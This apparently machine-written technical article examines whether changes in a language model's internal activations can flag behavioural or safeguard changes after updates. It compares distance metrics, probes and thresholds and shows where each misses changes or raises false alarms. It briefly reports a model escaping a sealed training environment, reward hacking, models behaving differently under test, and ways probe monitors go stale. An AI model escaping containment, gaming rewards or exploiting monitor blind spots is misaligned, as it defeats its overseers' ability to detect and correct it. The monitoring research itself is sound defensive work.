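# Representation drift as a monitoring signal for deployed AI models: false alarms and functional change

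## What is representation drift, and why monitor it?

Representation drift is a change over time in the numbers that an AI model computes internally for the same input. Engineers can record those numbers before and after updating a language model, measure the difference, and treat a large difference as a warning that the model's behaviour or safeguards have changed. The comparison takes little compute, and nobody has to grade any answers. However, the numbers can change a lot without affecting what the model does, and a small change can do real damage.

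The term "representation drift" comes from neuroscience, where it describes a gradual change in the neural activity that accompanies a familiar stimulus or action, while the perception or behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists do not fully understand why this happens, but possible causes include continued learning, changing connections between neurons, and noise.

### Activations and reference prompts

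A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* depends on the model's design and is often several thousand. These vectors are called activations, hidden states or representations. A single number in a vector rarely has a meaning that a person could name. Information tends to be encoded in directions, which are weighted combinations of many of the numbers.

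To compare two versions of a model, an engineer chooses a layer and a fixed set of *n* inputs, the reference prompts. The layer produces a vector for each token, so the engineer also needs a rule for getting one vector per prompt, such as taking the last token's vector or averaging over all the tokens. These vectors form the rows of a matrix X, with *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the length of each vector. Running the same prompts through the updated model gives a second matrix, Y. Matching rows of X and Y belong to the same prompt, so any difference between them comes from the model, apart from slight numerical noise in the hardware. The simplest measure of drift is the average straight-line distance between matching rows. Other measures first rotate one matrix to align it with the other, or compare only how the prompts' vectors are positioned relative to each other within each matrix.

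Two kinds of update common in this field are low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and quantisation. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) that freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Quantisation stores a model's numbers at lower precision, for instance 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces the memory needed to run it but introduces a small rounding error in almost every number. Both normally leave *d* unchanged, so X and Y have the same shape. A replacement model with a different architecture may have a different *d*, and then an engineer cannot simply subtract one matrix from the other.

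### Three meanings of drift

People who run AI systems use "drift" for at least three situations. The most relevant here is when the inputs stay the same but the model changes because someone fine-tuned it, compressed it or replaced it with a new release.

Inputs can also change while the model's weights stay the same, which engineers call data drift. Users of a tax-advice chatbot ask about different things in April than in October, so the average activation moves. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, lists detecting drift and degraded performance among the barriers to monitoring. It draws on earlier work by Dolin and colleagues, who describe detecting changes in the data alone as one of the initial difficulties once a system is in service.

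Finally, a long conversation can change a model's activations even when the model and the question stay the same. The model computes each token's vectors using the text that came before, so the same question produces different vectors, and perhaps different answers, at the start of a session and sixty turns later.

Reference prompts isolate changes in the model because the text stays constant. In live traffic the inputs can change too, so a jump in the drift score could come from new weights, a new group of customers or a run of unusually long sessions, and the operator can't tell which from the score alone. From here on, "drift" means a change in the model on the same inputs, unless stated otherwise.

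### Functional change

A functional change is a change in what the model or its safeguards do, such as the answers the model gives, the requests it refuses, or the rate at which a monitor flags prompts. Anyone evaluating a drift alarm has to specify which functional change they are using, because the verdict on the alarm can depend on that choice.

Take an invented test of 100 questions, given to a model before and after an update:

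| Questions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | wrong | right |
| 21–40 | right | wrong |
| 41–100 | right | right |

Both versions score 80 per cent, but they differ in correctness on 40 of the 100 questions, and a customer whose work depends on questions 21 to 40 now has a broken product. In general, two models with the same error rate *e* of at most one half can differ in correctness on any fraction of the questions from zero to 2*e*, so equal accuracy limits the disagreement but does not rule it out. If a drift monitor raised an alarm at this update, an evaluator who defines functional change as a change in accuracy would record a false alarm, while one who compares answers question by question would record the same alarm, from the same activations, as correct.

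Safeguards need to be checked separately from the model's answers. An update could leave every answer identical and still raise the share of prompts that a monitor flags from 1 per cent to 4 per cent, because the monitor uses the model's activations, which have changed.

The distance an activation moves does not determine whether the model's output changes, as a toy example shows. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the rest of the model answers "yes" if the first is positive and "no" otherwise. An update that moves the activation from (0.2, 5) to (0.2, 50) shifts it by 45 units, and the answer is still "yes". An update that moves it from the same starting point to (−0.1, 5) shifts it by only 0.3 units but changes the answer to "no". The harmless drift is 150 times as large as the harmful one. Real models use many directions at once, and different ones for different tasks, but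 an alarm based only on distance has the same problem.

### Probes, thresholds and error rates

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on activations to detect something, such as a harmful request. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies the activation vector *x* by a vector of learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b* to get the score *w·x + b*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016, who used it to find out what information a frozen model holds and at which layer. Later researchers turned probes into safety monitors for high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. These monitors often detect problems earlier and use less compute than classifiers that process text. They use less compute because the model has already computed the activations while answering.

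A probe gives each case a score, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that do. Even a small false-positive rate can create a lot of work. If a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are harmful, a probe with a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent flags 90 harmful prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones.

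Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ordering. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but risky as a description of a deployed monitor. For example, suppose harmless prompts score around −2, harmful ones score around 2, and the monitor flags anything above 0. If an update adds 3 to every score, the AUROC stays the same because the ordering has not changed, but the monitor now flags nearly everything.

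A monitor can score well without giving useful alarms, even when the model has not been updated. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which audits activation monitors for language-model agents, cites an earlier result in which a detector scored 0.998 but may not have been identifying malicious content. In another, a critic (a model that judges an agent's work) scored 0.94, but interventions based on it could still make the agent less successful.

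### Why operators want an internal signal

The obvious way to find out whether a model has changed is to compare its outputs with the correct ones. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues as saying that correct labels for a deployed system's outputs are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A bank that uses a model to assess loans, for example, may wait years to learn which loans failed. Activations, by contrast, are available as soon as the model processes a prompt.

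OpenAI also acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot test a model in every possible environment and has to rely on proxies. Rare failures may appear only after prolonged observation. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, though not always better. OpenAI found that models which reasoned a lot about being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. One of its remedies closely resembles a set of reference prompts. Different models continue a fixed set of real, de-identified conversations, each from the same point, so the inputs no longer differ between versions. This method still compares behaviour, and a person or an automated grader must judge the continuations.

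Frequent updates are another reason to monitor drift. Participants in the workshops behind NIST AI 800-4 said it was difficult to adapt to rapid vendor releases and to make sure, before a new feature goes live, that they can monitor it. Running a full round of behavioural tests for every fine-tune or change of precision is expensive. Running a few hundred reference prompts takes minutes, and operators could use a reliable drift score to decide which updates to test fully.

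This argument depends on the drift signal being reliable, and the signal has two limits whichever metric the operator picks. First, it is computed on a sample of reference prompts, so it may miss an update that changes the model's behaviour only on inputs unlike those prompts. Drift monitoring therefore still has part of the coverage problem it was supposed to relieve. Second, computing the signal requires access to the model's internals. Rao and colleagues list the lack of direct visibility into model properties as a separate gap. A company that rents a model through a vendor's interface generally receives text but no activations, so drift monitoring is mainly available to developers and to those who run models with public weights.

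### Activation monitoring in late 2026

For NIST AI 800-4, a report on monitoring deployed AI, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They found that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology were still at an early stage. Participants asked how to set a baseline for a system and how to choose the "deviation thresholds" that should trigger a review, which anyone building a drift alarm must also decide.

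The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2 December 2026), defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The institute judges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published the same day by researchers at the institute, draws on their tests of frontier models before release. It reports that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. It also notes that language models are now commonly used as monitors, alongside traditional security and network monitoring, to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning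 or both. If written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what models are doing, monitoring will have to rely more on internal signals, and it is not clear that these will be adequate. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), an institute report from May based partly on interviews with 25 experts, found that linear probes were starting to enter production for some uses, but judged methods that examine a model's internals too immature to make up for losses elsewhere.

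OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts of such probes in use. It describes a layered system for catching agents that act without authorisation or otherwise depart from what the company intends, with activation probes as "Layer 0". According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, since a language model reviews whatever they flag and an investigative agent looks further into what the reviewer finds suspicious. The reviewer also receives a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes do not flag because, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language account, *OpenAI*, the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

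The random sample is sensible because it lets the company estimate how many incidents the probes miss. If a 5 per cent sample contained three real incidents, the company could estimate about sixty in all the activity that the probes let through. But frontier reinforcement-learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Diario TI reports that in September the monitoring system took 15 minutes to catch a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed training environment. That success is probably no evidence about the probes, because frontier training runs skip them.

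These probes screen activity for signs of misbehaviour. They do not measure how much a model's activations have changed since its last release, but some changes can make them unreliable. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for an internal signal of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut such as exploiting a bug in the test. The study used simple synthetic code examples and took a difference in means, subtracting the average activation over one group of examples from the average over a contrasting group. The result is a direction in the model's activation space, and probes for the signal caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed. After the model is updated, however, the same concept may lie along a different direction, or the scores may shift past an old threshold. *From Probe Scores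 to Alarm Policies* therefore treats the problem of monitors going stale after model updates separately from their accuracy on the original model.

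## What does each distance metric count as change?

An update can change almost every number in a model's activations without changing any output. A drift alarm should not fire in such cases. The common metrics differ in which changes they ignore, and most also ignore some changes that alter the output.

### Reordered neurons and rotated hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain feed-forward blocks that process each token separately. A feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, applies the same simple function to every number in the result (each of these numbers is a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way leaves the block's function unchanged. After such a reordering, a monitor that subtracts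 the old model's fifth neuron from the new model's fifth would be comparing unrelated quantities.

Shuffling is not the only internal change an attention block can undergo without affecting its output. Each attention head computes "value" vectors, which an output matrix then combines. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that multiplying the values by any invertible matrix, and the output matrix by its inverse, changes nothing downstream. The invertible matrix could stretch one direction tenfold and shrink another to a tenth, so even a metric that ignores rotations would report a change in the value vectors.

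Monitors usually read the hidden states that pass between blocks, known as the residual stream. Every block reads from this running vector and adds its result back. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that an engineer can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. Let X hold the hidden states as rows and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that QQᵀ is the identity. The proof changes the weights in four places:

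- The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, becomes W·Q, so the model starts with XQ instead of X.
- Each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes QᵀW. Since (XQ)(QᵀW) = XW, the block receives what it always received.
- Each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes WQ, so the block's contribution has the same rotation as the rest of the stream.
- The final output matrix becomes QᵀW, which undoes the rotation.

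Between blocks, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so rotating a vector before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating it afterward. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the order matters for an arbitrary rotation. SliceGPT avoids this by moving the subtraction and the learned scales into the neighbouring weight matrices.

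Engineers use this freedom to compress models. SliceGPT rotates the hidden states so that the coordinates line up with the directions of greatest variation, then deletes the least important ones. It removed up to 25 per cent of Llama-2 70B's parameters while keeping 99 per cent of the model's performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses the same invariance for quantisation. Hidden states usually contain a few extremely large coordinates, which make 4-bit rounding inaccurate, and a rotation spreads their size over all the coordinates. *SpinQuant* (2024), which learns a rotation instead of picking a random one, measured this effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for a bell curve and grows with outliers. Kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers and fell to about 3 after a random rotation.

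An operator who compares a model with its QuaRot version therefore measures both the rotation, which doesn't affect the output, and the rounding error, which might. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost every vector nearly perpendicular to its original direction, so the raw distance is about 1.41 times the vector's length. The rounding error is too small to notice in that distance. Comparing outputs misses the rotation instead. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which gives its own proof that a rotated model's outputs are identical, notes that such transformations can generally go undetected.

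Ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to shuffle or rotate a model's coordinates much. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) compared models with descendants of the same base model and found that keeping every coordinate in its old place worked well, with 96.2 to 100 per cent retention across the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. No reordering with sign flips could match the full spaces of separately pretrained generations, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. A metric that ignores rotations is therefore most useful when a vendor replaces a model or rotates it for quantisation. It is less useful for a small fine-tune, where it can hide a rotation that matters.

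Sweeney also showed that reordering a model's coordinates and flipping some of their signs can break components attached to the model, even though it still computes the same function. In the experiment, a LoRA adapter classified film reviews with an accuracy of 0.945 on the original base model. On a copy changed in this way, the adapter scored 0.944 when Sweeney corrected it for both the order and the signs, but 0.523, about chance, when corrected only for the order. A frozen probe is vulnerable to the same problem.

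### Directions that later layers ignore

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix to produce one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Movement in a direction perpendicular to every row of that matrix has no direct effect on the logits.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's hidden states that have hardly any direct effect on its token scores. The matrix that converts hidden states into scores could use all 768 directions, since the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. But when the directions are ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, amplification drops almost to zero around the 755th.

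The model still uses those directions. Some neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively to them, which makes the hidden state longer. The final LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together. The most likely token usually stays the same, but the model becomes less confident in it. This counts as a functional change if the evaluator compares probabilities, but usually not if the evaluator compares only answers.

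An operator can't discard a direction just because the current token doesn't depend on it, since later tokens may. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with a one-word answer, the variation most closely tied to the predicted token occupied fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of 2,880 to 8,192. The direction of the predicted token was also nearly perpendicular to the directions in which hidden states varied most, at average angles of 84 to 87 degrees. These angles are limited evidence of special organisation, because directions in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular by default, and they don't make the high-variation directions irrelevant. When Guda disturbed the directions with the most variation, the generated text diverged immediately, while disturbing the next group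 changed it only several tokens later. The remaining dimensions vary little and align only weakly with the next token, but they were also necessary for generation at every step.

Sensitivity also varies among the directions that do matter. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned activations at an early layer towards various directions, kept their length fixed, and measured the effect near the end of the network. Small disturbances had little effect, a pattern called an activation plateau. Beyond the plateau, the most responsive directions affected the model's output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention that figure only to explain why they abandoned a single threshold for all directions, but a drift alarm with one distance threshold has the same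 problem.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, prove that the length of a displacement does not determine its effect on a linear readout. They split the displacement into a part along a chosen direction and a part perpendicular to it. Turning the perpendicular part to a different perpendicular direction leaves the total length unchanged but can make the readout fall instead of rise.

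Their experiments changed the input and kept the model fixed. They reworded multiple-choice questions, found cases where Qwen3-32B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and tried to repair them by adding a vector at one attention layer. The vector computed from the original question repaired 16 of 37 failures. Random vectors of matching size repaired none in 148 attempts, and vectors from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 in 148.

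The size of the displacement still carried some information. Hu and colleagues predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.953 by combining this size with the displacement's growth over a few layers and the model's margin on the original question, which is how far the right answer was ahead. The margin measures how close the model already was to changing its answer, which a drift score alone cannot measure.

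### Do similar outputs require similar activations?

A large drift score doesn't prove that a model's outputs have changed, because two models can give the same outputs with different activations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) examined the relationship between outputs and activations in models whose logits are dot products *f(x)·g(y)*, where *f(x)* is the final hidden state for input *x* and *g(y)* is the unembedding vector for token *y*. Standard language models have this form.

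Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to every token for every input. If their hidden states and unembedding vectors also span the whole space, which Nielsen and colleagues call the diversity condition, then an invertible matrix A maps one model's final hidden states onto the other's. The hidden states can differ by a rotation or a stretch, but not by a nonlinear map. GPT-2 Small has a dozen nearly unused directions, which suggests that a real model may only barely meet the diversity condition.

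The guarantee does not hold for nearly equal outputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical, while no linear map comes close to matching their hidden states. Their construction groups hidden states by answer and swaps the groups' positions, together with the matching unembedding vectors. Each group still lies closest to its own answer but now has different neighbours. Lengthening the unembedding vectors then makes both models more confident and shrinks the probabilities of the neighbouring answers towards zero. The models' outputs differ only in those probabilities, so the KL divergence shrinks too.

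In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two sets of hidden states stayed at about 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states and saw a similar swap. In one training run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18. However, the divergence between the two models' outputs was about 1.1, too large for them to count as nearly identical. The result therefore shows only that equally good models can differ internally.

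A stricter measure of output distance does limit how different the hidden states can be. The limit is 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and ε is the output distance, and it is informative only when it is below 1. With 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be under about 0.00012. All these results concern the final hidden state, but many monitors read earlier layers, for which the corresponding theory is still an open problem.

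In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that when two networks are minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task, a linear match at the last layer forces matches at earlier layers, down to individual neurons. They conclude that the choice of metric matters little in that case. Large language models are probably far from minimal, since SliceGPT could remove a quarter of one with almost no loss of performance. An operator therefore cannot infer from a large drift score that the outputs have changed.

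### The formulas

As before, X and Y hold the old and new models' activations on the same *n* reference prompts. The norm ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, follow the usual practice of centring each matrix (subtracting each column's mean) and then dividing it by its norm.

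**Raw distance** is ‖X − Y‖ / ‖X‖, normally without centring. It ignores nothing.

**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** is what remains after the best rotation or reflection of one matrix onto the other:

*d*² = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. This distance ignores rotations, reflections and reorderings. If the data are centred and normalised, it also ignores a constant shift and a uniform change of scale. Ding and colleagues report the squared version, which runs from 0 to 2 on normalised data.

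**Linear CKA** compares two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list the dot product of every pair of prompts within each model:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of pairwise similarities, with each table read as a single long vector. It is 1 for identical geometry and ignores the same changes as the normalised Procrustes distance. But Procrustes adds up the singular values of XᵀY, while CKA adds up their squares, so a few strong directions can dominate CKA.

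**The Spearman correlation of two RDMs** compares only the order of the distances. For each model, an analyst computes the distance between every pair of prompts and ranks the distances from smallest to largest, then correlates the two models' ranks. Rotation, uniform scaling and any other change that preserves the order have no effect. Adding the same vector to every representation leaves straight-line distances unchanged, but it can change cosine distances (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors). *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) uses cosine distance to test whether two random halves of a model's coordinates give the same ordering. Rotating one representation cut that agreement from 0.903 to nearly zero while CKA stayed at 1.000, so a tool that reads only some of the coordinates can fail without any change in CKA.

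**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. It does not count any invertible linear map as change, even one that stretches the representation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute over whether this is wise. Raghu and colleagues argued that a following linear layer could undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues replied that when there are more coordinates than inputs, all representations of full rank count as equivalent. Drift monitoring normally has more coordinates than inputs. With 300 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, CCA would give almost any two models a perfect similarity score.

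*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects these formulas to what a linear readout can extract. For a random target over the prompts, one can fit the best linear readout to each model and compare the two sets of predictions. CKA and CCA both measure the average agreement over many such targets, with different penalties on the readout's weights. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the predictions agree closely on average, but they can also agree closely when the distance is not small.

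This result is of limited use for alarms for two reasons. It is an average over all targets, but an operator may care about only one, such as whether a request is harmful. It also relies on fitting a new readout to each model, whereas a deployed probe keeps its old weights, as does any later layer that the update did not change.

### A worked example

In a simple example, four prompts have activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The output layer adds the two coordinates, and the model answers "yes" if the sum is positive. The sums are 2, −2, 1 and −1, so the answers are yes, no, yes and no.

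Rotating the points by 90 degrees gives (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The raw distance between the original and rotated points is 1.41 times their norm, the Procrustes distance is 0 and CKA is 1. If the output weights rotate too, from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), the weighted sums are still 2, −2, 1 and −1.

Adding a third coordinate with the values 3, 3, −3 and −3 to the original points changes the geometry but not the output, because the output layer multiplies that coordinate by zero. XᵀX has 8 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 8, 2 and 36, and all the other entries are zero. CKA is therefore (8² + 2²) / (√(8² + 2²) · √(8² + 2² + 36²)), or 0.22. The squared norms of X and Y are 10 and 46, and the nuclear norm of XᵀY is 10, so the squared Procrustes distance on normalised data is 2 − 20/√460 = 1.07, and the distance is 1.03.

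The table gives these results along with those for other changes to the same four points. Raw distance is relative to the old norm, Procrustes distance uses centred and normalised data, and the RDMs use straight-line distances.

| Change | Does the output change? | Raw distance | Procrustes distance | CKA | RDM correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the coordinates and the output weights | No | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
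| Rotate by 90° and rotate the output weights | No | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotate by 90° and keep the old output weights | Two answers flip | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Double every coordinate | Sums double, same answers | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a third coordinate with output weight 0 | No | 1.90 | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Add 3 to every first coordinate | Two answers flip | 1.90 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Move the last point to (0.6, −0.4) | One answer flips | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

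All four metrics show a large change when the third coordinate appears, although the output is identical. CCA would show none, because a linear map can recover the old coordinates from the new ones.

Adding 3 to every first coordinate has the reverse effect. All the answers become "yes", but Procrustes, CKA and the RDM correlation detect no change because the points keep their positions relative to each other. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma-2-9B along a direction associated with wealth and obtained completions about poverty from a neutral prompt. An update that added one such vector to every activation could similarly change a real model's behaviour broadly, and any metric that centres the data would not detect it at that layer. Raw distance detects the shift, but gives it the same value, 1.90, as the harmless change to the third coordinate.

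The two rotation rows have the same before-and-after activations, but the output changes in only one of them because their output weights differ. No formula that uses only X and Y can tell the rows apart, so geometry alone cannot establish whether a model's function has changed. A monitor also needs information about how later layers or probes use the activations.

### How the scores grow with small noise

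Metrics also differ in how fast they rise under small changes, such as those from mild quantisation. Suppose ‖X‖ = 1 and Y = X + *e*E, where E is random noise with norm 1 and *e* scales it. The raw distance is exactly *e*.

The Procrustes distance can't exceed *e*, since leaving Y unrotated is always an option. For small *e*, the best rotation is close to the identity and cancels the part of the noise that acts like a small rotation. The remaining distance is *c·e*, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1, so the squared distance grows in proportion to *e*².

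For CKA, multiply out the new table of dot products:

YYᵀ = XXᵀ + *e*(XEᵀ + EXᵀ) + *e*²EEᵀ

For small *e*, the middle term dominates the change, so the angle θ between the old and new tables is proportional to *e*. CKA is the cosine of that angle, approximately 1 − θ²/2, so 1 − CKA grows in proportion to *e*².

The four points show this pattern. Stretching the second coordinate by 10 per cent gives a Procrustes distance of 0.039 and a 1 − CKA of 0.0012. Stretching it by 20 per cent gives 0.077 and 0.0051, so doubling the change roughly doubles the Procrustes distance and roughly quadruples 1 − CKA. The RDM correlation instead stays at 1 until two distances swap order or a tie breaks, and then drops abruptly.

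Squaring a distance affects any comparison of false-alarm rates. With *c* equal to 1 and an alarm threshold of 0.05, the Procrustes distance triggers at 5 per cent noise, while its square triggers only at about 22 per cent. The two scores contain the same information, so the apparent difference in sensitivity comes entirely from squaring. An operator can compare Procrustes with CKA fairly by using the square root of 1 − CKA or by setting each threshold from that metric's own scores on harmless updates.

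The number of prompts also matters. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has millions of adjustable angles, and 300 prompts are too few to determine them. For very small random noise, the best rotation can then cancel about 96 per cent of the squared error, reducing *c* to about 0.19. Fitting the rotation on some prompts and measuring the distance on others avoids this underestimate. CKA has a related weakness. Raju cites work by Murphy and colleagues showing that its standard estimate can be spuriously high with few samples and many dimensions.

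## Which distance metrics follow changes in function?

A metric computed only from activations cannot prove that a model's function has changed, but it might still rise with functional change often enough to be useful. In 2021, Ding and colleagues proposed testing metrics for sensitivity and specificity. A sensitive metric responds to changes that affect function, and a specific one stays low when a change does not. In a drift monitor, poor sensitivity leads to missed changes and poor specificity leads to false alarms.

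The procedure starts with a collection of representations whose function is known, for example from the accuracy of a probe trained on each one. The analyst takes the most accurate representation as the reference and computes how far each of the others is from it in distance and in accuracy. The metric's score is the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if a greater distance always goes with a greater difference in accuracy and about 0 if they are unrelated. An inaccurate reference would work less well, because two inaccurate models can make entirely different mistakes and so be far apart even though their accuracy is the same.

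### Deleting parts of BERT

Ding and colleagues began with two simpler tests on BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. To test sensitivity, they found the principal components of the last layer's activations, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They then deleted components, starting with the lowest-ranked, and measured how well a probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe was 80 per cent accurate with all the components, and guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

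The test covered CKA, Procrustes and projection-weighted CCA, a version of CCA that weights directions by how much of the layer's activity they account for. A metric counted as detecting the damage once its distance exceeded the average distance between BERT models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights.

| Metric | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
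|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA exceeded its threshold. An operator couldn't use these thresholds for a real alarm because they are averages, so many models that differ only in their seed would exceed them.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out why CKA reacts so late. Let λᵢ be the variance along component *i*. If random noise of equal variance replaces component *k*, CKA falls from 1 to approximately

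(sum of λᵢ² over all components except *k*) / (sum of λᵢ² over all components)

The same formula, without the squares, holds for a close relative of the Procrustes distance. Suppose one component has 90 per cent of the variance and another has 10, and noise replaces the smaller one. CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99, while the normalised Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.45. A probe that relied on the smaller component would now perform at chance.

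To test specificity, Ding and colleagues compared the layers of BERT models trained from different seeds. They expected the same layer in two such models to be more alike than distant layers within one model. Projection-weighted CCA, the most sensitive metric, had the worst specificity. It put the two models' seventh layers further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did best, while Procrustes could distinguish layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

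### The benchmark scores

The full benchmark used the rank correlation. These are its results for language models:

| What varied | Functional difference | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe accuracy, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
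| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on trick sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes seldom had the best score, but it was within 0.02 of the best in every row except the last. Its average over the language tests was 0.58, only slightly higher than CKA's 0.56 and projection-weighted CCA's 0.54.

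The high correlations in the first three rows come from drastic changes, such as moving to another layer or deleting most of the components. The fine-tuning row is closer to a real update. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentences only, yet the distances still correlated with accuracy on the trick ones. A set of reference prompts can therefore sometimes reveal a change in behaviour on inputs unlike those prompts. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the ranks.

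No metric reliably followed changes in function when the models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning. On the numbers test, chance could explain the correlations at most layers. The metrics also failed on 100 image classifiers tested with 19 kinds of image corruption, where the average correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that differences from pretraining are hard to separate from those due to fine-tuning. The second explanation would matter most to an operator whose vendor replaces a model with a newly pretrained one.

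### Has the ranking held?

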